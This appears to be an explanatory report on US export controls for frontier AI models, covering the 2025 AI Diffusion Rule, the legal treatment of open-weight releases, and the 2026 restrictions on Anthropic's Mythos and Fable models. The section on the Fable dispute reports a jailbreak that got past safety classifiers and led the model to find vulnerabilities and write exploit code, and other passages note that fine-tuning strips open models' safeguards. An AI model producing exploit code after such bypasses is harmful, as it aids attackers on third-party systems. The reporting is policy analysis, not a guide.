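# Tiered US access restrictions on frontier AI models and open-weight releases abroad

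## Model weights, hosted access and US export law

The United States has long restricted exports of civilian technology with military uses, and since January 2025 it has tried to do the same with advanced artificial intelligence. The measures cover frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the chips that train and run them. They have changed from a three-tier export rule in 2025 to orders, licences and lists of approved partners in 2026. All of them sort countries or organisations by degree of access into groups called access tiers, and reserve the fullest access for a small number.

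Developers in China and elsewhere publish models that anyone can download. A capable one gives a country in a low tier at least part of what the US restrictions deny it. How much depends on what the restrictions cover and on how US export law treats freely available model weights.

### Three ways of reaching a model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, plus a comparatively small amount of code that applies them. Training sets the weights through a long series of small adjustments on expensive hardware, and afterwards they determine how the model responds to any input. Training accounts for nearly all the cost, and copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour.

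An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still use and alter it, which is what matters to a country under restriction. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and serves customers itself or through chosen partners.

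Most people use AI through hosted access, in which the model runs on the provider's computers and customers send it prompts over the internet. The provider can refuse an account, monitor the traffic and end the service at any moment, but it cannot take back answers it has already given. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Providers can also restrict hosted access much more selectively. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to the law firm Steptoe.

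A second route is to give a private copy of the weights to a selected recipient, such as a cloud company or a government agency that wants to run the model on its own machines. The developer chooses who gets a copy but has less control after delivery. It no longer sees the prompts unless the recipient agrees to report them, and it can end the use only if the recipient deletes the file when asked or a technical lock holds. Control then rests mostly on contract and law. Export law matters more here than for any other route, because sending the copy on to another country can itself require a licence. No contract binds a thief who copies the file, and the developer may not know that the stolen copy exists.

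Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer deny people access to them. It can take down the download page, but not the copies people have already made. Özcan and colleagues add that users can cheaply remove a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, and sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms give the developer little control. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. A company that hosts an open-weight model still controls its own service, but a customer it turns away can use the same model through another host or run it on their own hardware.

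### The export regulations

US controls on civilian technology rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Treasury administers financial sanctions and the State Department regulates arms exports under separate laws (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*), so an item that the EAR does not restrict may still be restricted under those laws.

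Under BIS's *Part 734*, the items "subject to the EAR" are everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and certain foreign-made items. Most items under this jurisdiction don't need a licence. Whether a particular transaction needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS lists the more sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, each under an export control classification number (ECCN). Where a licence is required, the exporter may still not have to apply for one if the transaction meets the conditions of a licence exception, which is a standing permission.

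The EAR sorts destinations into country groups, which are lists that BIS attaches to the regulations. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Group A:5 contains close allies and partners. These groups made the EAR a tiered system long before anyone applied it to AI. For example, a foreign-made product with controlled US content stays outside US jurisdiction for most destinations if that content is no more than 25 percent of the product's value. The ceiling is 10 percent for a handful of embargoed or terrorism-listed countries, and for some sensitive goods there is no allowance.

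The EAR define "export" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include sending an item out of the United States by any means, including electronic transmission. Shipping an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and may need a US licence even if no American takes part. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

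The deemed-export rule depends on whether there has been a "release", which happens when an inspection or exchange reveals the technology to a foreign person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order, concludes that giving someone access to model weights is probably a release. It is disputed whether a hosted model's answers can also be one, and the 2026 restrictions made the question urgent.

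BIS normally changes licence requirements by publishing a rule. It can also send a single company an is-informed letter to inform it that it now needs a licence for specified items. These letters let the government act within hours, but because they are confidential, other companies have to guess whether the same reasoning applies to them.

The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction furthest abroad. It covers foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or that are made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS has issued several versions, each limited to certain goods and usually to certain destinations or buyers. The rule has the most effect on semiconductors, because chip factories in Taiwan or South Korea depend on tools built with American technology. A chip that has never been in the United States may therefore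 need a US licence to be shipped from Taiwan to China. In November 2026 BIS kept the worldwide scope of the version for advanced computing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

For a time BIS applied the same logic to models. It asserted jurisdiction over weights produced abroad in a data centre full of controlled chips, under ECCN 4E091, a classification for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. BIS never enforced the classification and removed it in the same November rule. As of December 2026, no standing US rule controls model weights as such.

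### The exclusion for published material

The regulations exclude many kinds of material, but the exclusion that matters for AI is the one for published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes making it available through libraries, open conferences, subscriptions open to anyone, or a website that the public can reach.

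A developer who puts a model's weights on a public download site appears to meet this test. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it doesn't matter which of the two the weights are. Some open-weight licences limit what users may do with the file, and a licence that forbade redistribution would raise doubt about the "without restrictions" condition, but the usual open-weight release does not.

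The exclusion concerns jurisdiction, the first of the two questions above. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so no licence or licence exception is needed, whether the recipient is a laboratory in Beijing or a student in Ohio. The foreign direct product rule does not change this. BIS lists foreign direct products among the items subject to the EAR, but the exclusions apply to that whole list. A Chinese model trained on American-designed chips would therefore fall outside the regulations once its developer published it.

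If a licence requirement applies to a closed-weight model, its developer must ask permission before sending the weights to one company in a restricted country, but can publish the same weights worldwide without asking anybody. The model's legal status therefore depends on whether the developer chooses to publish it. Similarly, under the neighbouring section on fundamental research, results that researchers intend to publish are outside the EAR, but they come under it if the company decides to keep them proprietary.

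The exclusion covers only the material itself. Separate restrictions still limit what US persons may do to help foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, and Treasury sanctions are a different body of law. BIS has also written two exceptions into section 734.7, for some encryption software and for computer files that are ready for use by a machine making firearms. Both kinds of material can be on the open internet and remain subject to the EAR. The exclusion is a regulatory choice that BIS has narrowed before, though a similar exception for model weights would face the free-speech arguments that encryption provoked in the 1990s.

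Cremean writes that open-source models cannot be subjected to export controls, and treats open-weight models as slightly better protected because their developers withhold code and data. That distinction matters for a competitor who wants to learn how a model was made, but it does little to help a government keep a capability from another country, which needs only the weights and hardware to run them.

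### Foreign availability

American law has long used the term "foreign availability" to mean that a comparable item exists abroad, outside US control, which weakens the argument for controlling the American one. BIS still has a procedure for assessing foreign availability, and its *§ 768.6 Criteria* lists four requirements: the item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a non-US source, exist in large enough quantity to make the US control ineffective, and be of comparable quality.

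Foreign availability once limited US export controls more strictly than it does now. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that under the Export Administration Act, as amended in 1988, the government could not keep a national-security control that no other country shared unless it had found that there was no foreign availability. The act's findings, reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), call for eliminating foreign availability through negotiation wherever possible, which means persuading the other supplier to control the item too. The 2018 statute only requires BIS to weigh certain factors before it controls an emerging technology: how far foreign countries have developed it, what the control would do to its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad.

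In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, warns that when the United States refuses buyers, they turn to other suppliers, and other countries develop alternatives to serve them. These alternatives may be worse than the American product at first, "but they're better than nothing". His examples include night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He also notes that goods sold freely end up in China and Russia too, and that under-controlling has its own costs.

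Open-weight models from foreign developers can easily meet three of the four criteria. The developer is a non-US source, and the model is available in fact for as long as its public download page stays up. Quantity is a real constraint for machine tools, since a foreign factory may make good lathes but too few of them, but a single upload of a model supplies every country at once. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on comparable quality. The useful measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed-weight model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, so a substitute may be good enough for translation well before it is good enough for finding software flaws.

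Quantity does come back in another form, because a model that nobody has the hardware to run is not much of a substitute.

### Chips, weights and hosted use

A tiered rule can restrict chips, model weights or hosted use, and publishing a model's weights affects each restriction differently. The GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that the 2025 rule required licences for both chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The June 2026 order targeted two named models that customers accessed through a hosted service.

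Publishing a model's weights does not add to the world's supply of chips. If anything, it makes chips more valuable to countries that could never have trained the model themselves, which is most countries. Just Security expects most governments, universities and startups to build on open models because they cannot afford to make their own. Once the weights are public, a chip restriction limits how many people in such a country can use the model at once and how far the country can adapt it, but no longer determines whether the country has a capable model. The weak point of a chip restriction is rented computing, because a customer can use chips in a third country without importing any. BIS (2026) gave that as the reason for its November rule.

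Open-weight releases abroad weaken restrictions on weights more than they weaken the other two kinds of restriction. The US can still keep a particular model's weights out of a country, but this only withholds what that model can do that the best published model cannot. If the published model is six months behind, the restriction delays access to those capabilities by roughly six months, and the US has to restrict each new release to maintain that delay.

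A hosted service supplies computing along with the model. A customer who loses access can download a replacement model, but must then find chips or another host, as well as people able to run the system. This may be easy for a large company but too difficult for a small ministry. The United States also loses oversight when foreign customers move from an American service to a model on their own machines, because the provider can no longer watch for misuse or cut them off.

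Assessing each restriction requires asking both whether a substitute exists and what a country in a lower tier still cannot do once a comparable model is free to download.

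## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: three tiers and an exemption for published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule was the broadest of the US restrictions. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country and added a new one for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. Its exceptions depended mostly on where the buyer had its headquarters. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and data-centre operators had until January 2026 to meet the strictest security conditions.

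Since October 2022, BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China, because Chinese military and intelligence services could use them. Some Chinese companies responded by buying through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier rules did not cover, and BIS concluded that it needed to be able to examine sales everywhere. It also worried that if a company gathered enough chips to train a frontier model in a country with weak security, a hostile state might get hold of the chips or the finished model.

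### Who was in each tier

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 other jurisdictions. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had acted against diversion (passing goods on to a forbidden buyer) and whose firms it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list that includes China.

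Every other country was in Tier 2, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. The tiers split the European Union, since Poland, Austria, Portugal and some other members were not in Tier 1.

BIS considered both where a company was located and where it, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faced the same presumption of refusal as a buyer in China.

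### What each tier could get in chips

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training AI when BIS wrote the rule, has a TPP of about 15,800. The worldwide licence requirement began at 4,800 TPP, or lower for some densely built chips.

A company with both its site and its headquarters in Tier 1 could buy unlimited chips under a licence exception. It had to certify once that it would not transfer the chips to companies from outside Tier 1, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the new control on weights. Buyers in Tier 3 still needed a licence, which BIS presumed it would refuse. Buyers in Tier 2 had four routes, each with its own limit.

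| Route into a Tier 2 country | Ceiling | Rough equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved national data-centre operator | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
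| Approved global data-centre operator from Tier 1 | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power in any one country outside Tier 1, and 25 percent in all of them together | Depends on the company's size |

The allowance for small orders covered a buyer's whole corporate group and counted shipments from all suppliers. A buyer that exceeded it needed a licence. BIS presumed approval until the chips it had licensed for the buyer's country reached 790 million TPP, and refused applications after that. A government could double its country's limit by giving the US government suitable security assurances. The list of countries that had done so is empty in AGORA's archived copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

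Companies planning large data centres could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to become a "validated end user", a status for vetted operators. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company with this status received its own allowance and no longer drew on its host country's total. Companies from outside Tier 3 could apply for the national version of the status, one country at a time. BIS set the allowances for national validated end users so that each operator would stay about twelve months behind the clusters that frontier developers would need.

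The global version was open only to companies from Tier 1, such as the large American cloud providers. A single approval allowed them to build anywhere outside Tier 3, within the percentages in the table. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

These ceilings limited training much more than use. Over three months at 40 percent of their rated speed, 1,700 H100s perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold for the weights control. A country's entire ordinary allowance, pooled in one cluster, could just pass that threshold. Running a finished model takes far less computation, so a university or ministry in Tier 2 could have downloaded an open-weight model and served its own staff with a small part of the smallest allowance. This broadly matched BIS's aim of letting Tier 2 buyers develop any model short of the frontier.

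### The control on model weights

BIS controlled weights separately because they are the hardest part of a model for an adversary to reproduce. The design and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but training new weights for a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. BIS also noted that anyone who holds the weights can remove safeguards more easily.

The new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). BIS explained that a simple model with N weights takes about 2N operations to process each piece of training data and another 4N to work out how the weights should change, so training on D pieces takes about 6ND operations. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion pieces of text would take 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 1.02 × 10^26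 operations, just over the threshold.

The total included operations spent on fine-tuning and, in some cases, on another model that generated training data. If more than ten percent of the training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. Without this provision, a developer could have trained a small model on the outputs of a large controlled one, a technique called distillation, and exported the small model freely.

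A developer needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS presumed that it would refuse the licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside Tier 1, so Tier 2 had an allowance for chips but none for weights. A company in India could buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but it could expect BIS to refuse a licence for the weights of a covered model.

A licence exception also let companies from Tier 1 receive and store covered weights in any Tier 1 or Tier 2 country, if the facility met security conditions that AGORA reproduces. An outside assessor had to certify every year that the facility met the standard the US government sets for its own sensitive cloud systems. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data, vet everyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence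 services of a Tier 3 country.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the whole model within six months could offer only a narrow, reviewed interface. For a trillion-weight model stored in two terabytes, the threshold is about 130 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

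BIS controlled only where a model's weights were kept and who held them, so customers abroad could still use the most capable American models through apps and programming interfaces. This made the rule much narrower than the June 2026 order, which covered access by any foreign person. The Diffusion Rule also exempted regular employees of Tier 1 companies from the deemed-export requirement, so a Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory needed no licence to work with covered weights.

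BIS based its claim over closed models trained abroad on the chips used to train them. It already asserted jurisdiction over advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology. It now treated a foreign data centre equipped with such chips as a plant, and the model weights as the plant's product. If a French company trained a closed model above the threshold in Paris on Nvidia chips, it needed a US licence to send the weights to a company in Brazil, and BIS would presumably have refused it. Further training on other hardware did not remove this requirement. BIS considered training on this scale impossible without advanced chips and related equipment, so it expected the claim to cover many foreign developers. The claim also legally covered Chinese laboratories with Nvidia chips, though BIS had no obvious way to learn what they did with their own weights.

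BIS also warned cloud companies that they might be aiding a violation if they helped a customer from outside Tier 1 train a covered model and the customer then sent the weights abroad without a licence.

### Published weights and a threshold that could only rise

None of this applied to open-weight models. Published weights already fell outside the regulations under section 734.7, and a note to ECCN 4E091 repeated this. The conditions for data-centre operators, which AGORA also reproduces, end with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication" that allowed operators to publish weights, data or code without breaching the conditions.

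BIS presented the exemption as a judgement about the models of the time. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers used less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had better training methods that they did not share.

BIS weighed the remaining risk against several benefits. With published weights, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattack, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models' dangers themselves. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, which had recommended that the government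 monitor open models and keep the option of restricting future ones.

BIS also excluded some closed models, so that American developers would not need licences for models weaker than one anyone could download. It reasoned that nobody with bad intentions would bother to steal such a model. The preamble describes the excluded models as "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model, but the legal test compares the number of operations used in training.

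The test started with the most advanced published model, as judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The threshold was the estimated number of operations needed to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations was not subject to the control. *The Parting Blow*, an account of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a threshold that rises as developers publish better open models. BIS added that the threshold should not fall when training methods improve, so it could only rise.

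An exporter could make this judgement itself, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. It could also ask BIS for a ruling.

Many companies build products by training open models further, so BIS had to decide when the result counted as a new model. It excluded a closed model derived from a published one from the controls unless the developer had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 training operations, or more than 25 percent of the operations estimated for the best open model, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the classification itself uses 2.5 × 10^25.

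### A worked example

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no published model comes near it. Because the model exceeds 10^26 operations, the company needs a licence or the Tier 1 exception to send the weights abroad. A foreign laboratory then publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which becomes the most advanced open model in the world.

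The control no longer applies to the foreign model once it is published, even if the laboratory trained it on Nvidia chips. The effect on the American model depends on how efficiently the laboratory trained its own. If its training was about as efficient as the best published methods allow, an equally capable model would also take about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that becomes the new threshold. The American model is below that threshold, so the company no longer needs a licence under ECCN 4E091 to send the weights anywhere, including to China. The separate restrictions on military users and sanctioned parties still apply.

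If the laboratory wasted computation, and the best published methods could have produced an equally capable model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rises only to that number and the American model remains subject to the control. If the laboratory had unusually good methods and kept them secret, matching its model with published methods might take 5 × 10^26 operations, and every closed model below that number would be free of the control.

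The calculation does not include the American model's ability. In the first case, the model would leave the control even if its developer's private training methods made it better than the open model. A closed model that took 4 × 10^26 operations would stay under control even if it scored worse than the open model. This is a serious flaw, because BIS itself cited private methods as one reason closed models were ahead.

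With a threshold of 3 × 10^26 operations, the allowance for further training rises from 2.5 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25. A company could add that much training to the open model, keep the result closed and export it without a licence. The total would be 3.75 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained from scratch with that many operations would be controlled.

BIS would normally have to assess whether a comparable foreign item exists before relaxing a control because of foreign availability. In this example, a foreign laboratory's upload could relax the control without any decision by BIS. An American company could act on the change as soon as it had guidance or an official opinion to rely on.

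### How well training compute measures ability

BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. It pointed to research showing that, for a given model design, performance improves with more training operations. Compute is also a practical measure because developers decide how many operations to use before training, so they know in advance whether a model will need a licence. Tests of ability can be run only once the model exists, and they are easier to dispute. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

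The research holds the design constant, but in practice developers keep improving both designs and training methods, so a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations. A closed model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could therefore become as capable as the models BIS set out to control and still not need a licence. BIS could lower the threshold only by writing a new rule.

According to BIS, developers were also using several times more computation for training each year. If a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2025 and quadrupled that amount each year, it would use 1.6 × 10^27 in 2027. A fixed threshold would therefore soon have covered many ordinary commercial models. The exclusion tied to open models would have partly solved this problem by raising the threshold as open models improved.

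A model that works through a problem at length before answering can do better than one that answers at once, but the rule counts the operations used in training, not those a model uses to answer. Two models with the same count could therefore differ considerably in ability.

Relying on aggregate benchmarks is also a problem. BIS was mainly worried about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military uses and surveillance, and an average over widely used benchmarks may be a poor measure of any of these risks. Because the lag between closed and open models varies by task, an open model that was strong in general but poor at finding software flaws could have exempted from the controls a closed model that was very good at finding them. Training compute is a reasonable way to choose which models the government should examine, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous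 or that an open one can replace it.

### Arguments for and against the rule

The best argument for the weights control is that a leak cannot be undone. A terrorist group or hostile state that obtained a dangerous model's weights would have the model permanently, so it made sense to start with few copies in secure places. BIS wanted each new generation of models to spread in stages, so that governments and developers had time to understand the risks and find safeguards. Foreign users lost little because they could still use hosted models.

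A cap on chips can work for years even if other countries want to fill the gap, because a competing supplier has to manufacture every chip. The exceptions also gave foreign companies a reason to improve their security. When it announced the rule, BIS promised access to models and large clusters to those willing to accept safety and security measures.

In January 2025, no known open model had reached the threshold for the weights control, so a company that could not get the weights of a covered model had no equivalent to download. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that three provisions, including the exemption for published weights, made the control "largely symbolic", but that overstates their effect at the time.

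The essay is right, however, that open models limited what the control could achieve. The rule did not restrict hosted access, so a company in Tier 2 could already use the best American models under the provider's supervision. It could not get its own copy of those models to run unsupervised and modify freely. Somewhat less capable open-weight models offered that freedom, so the control withheld only the difference in capability. BIS conceded part of this when it wrote that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

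The caps on chips applied to many countries that the United States had no quarrel with. Some of them might have turned to other suppliers, a risk Reinsch warned about for export controls in general. The rule was also hard to apply. ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find it very difficult to classify a closed model by comparing it with an open one.

At the end of January 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* that it expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating officials under President Trump. His administration did restrict particular models in 2026, but it had abandoned this rule long before then.

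### Non-enforcement and removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it would repeal and replace them. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations in the meantime, so a company that sent covered weights abroad without a licence would still have broken the regulations and would have been relying on the department's promise not to act.

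In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, whether Commerce should have submitted this change to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses and the head of the GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule through special procedures.

In decision B-337935 of 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was also a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it. Commerce had argued that the press release was only a first step towards repeal and that enforcement was an internal matter. GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished and so not yet open to review, but it treated non-enforcement as a separate and final decision. The promise applied to every exporter and in practice suspended all the licensing and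 reporting duties in the Diffusion Rule. GAO contrasted this with cases in which an agency had merely changed its enforcement priorities or the timing of penalties. It also quoted Commerce's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

GAO's decision confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after Commerce had disowned it, but it did not lead the department to enforce the rule. ECCN 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two of its models. BIS formally removed the 22-month-old classification on 19 November 2026, in its rule on remote access to AI chips.

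## The 2026 restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by sending the company an is-informed letter. It did not use ECCN 4E091, which covered weights, because it wanted to stop foreigners from using models whose weights they never received. The department withdrew the letter 18 days later. By then, the White House had begun asking developers to release new models first to organisations it had approved, and it continued to do so after the letter was withdrawn.

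### Launch, letter and shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a group of companies and agencies. At that stage Anthropic chose the members of this programme, Project Glasswing, itself. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), members used the model to fix flaws in their own systems and browsers.

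On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). One of the most important safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that harmful ones were less likely to get through.

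Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central clause, which required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. The clause also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers in California. Under the EAR, a "foreign person" can be an individual or a company incorporated abroad, but not a permanent resident of the United States.

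The order took effect immediately. It applied to foreigners in the United States as well as those abroad, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

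The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the Amazon researchers had found. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak that gave users an operable cyber weapon. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

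Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, part of the open-weight K2 series from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

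Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Commerce published no evidence of its own. If Anthropic was right, a model that was free to download could produce everything the Amazon researchers had got out of Fable, so the order kept none of it from foreigners.

The order may still have been reasonable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and Fable is the same model behind stronger safeguards. An official could accept that this jailbreak was minor and still take it as a sign that someone would soon find a much broader one. Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But it argued that every hosted model has this weakness, and that withdrawing models over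 narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

After the dispute, the company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already provide. This criterion resembles the foreign availability test in export law. The other criteria are how wide a range of attacks the jailbreak helps with, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

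### The exemption and the withdrawal

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), and Chatham House notes that all were American. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

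Fable 5 remained under the original restriction even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. Those safeguards depended on classifiers that someone had just bypassed, whereas Anthropic could protect Mythos, a specialist tool, by limiting it to vetted organisations. Anthropic could not do the same for Fable because it was a product that anyone could sign up for.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement. He cited a new BIS evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and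 computing power for joint research. Nobody outside the talks could tell whether the classifier or the promises had persuaded the department.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations on the list, and said it was still coordinating with the government about the rest of the Glasswing programme, at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to a bank in London, for example, but it still waited for the government's agreement.

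### Whether a hosted answer is an export

When someone in Paris asks a hosted model a question, only the text of the reply leaves the provider's computers. The Commerce Department had never before treated this as an export, and the letter gave no reason for the change.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for an item subject to the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Both grounds apply only if the company is exporting, reexporting or transferring something.

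The critics can cite three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

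The Harvard Law Review essay also argues that giving someone access to Fable does not meet the definition of a "release". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology, and a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay considers that Commerce might reply that a rival could copy the model by distillation. A similar issue already arises with ordinary software, where the EAR's deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code (the version a computer runs), even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code.

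The government's case is strongest when it comes to foreign employees who handle the weights directly. But few people do, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them may be the researchers best able to fix the safeguards.

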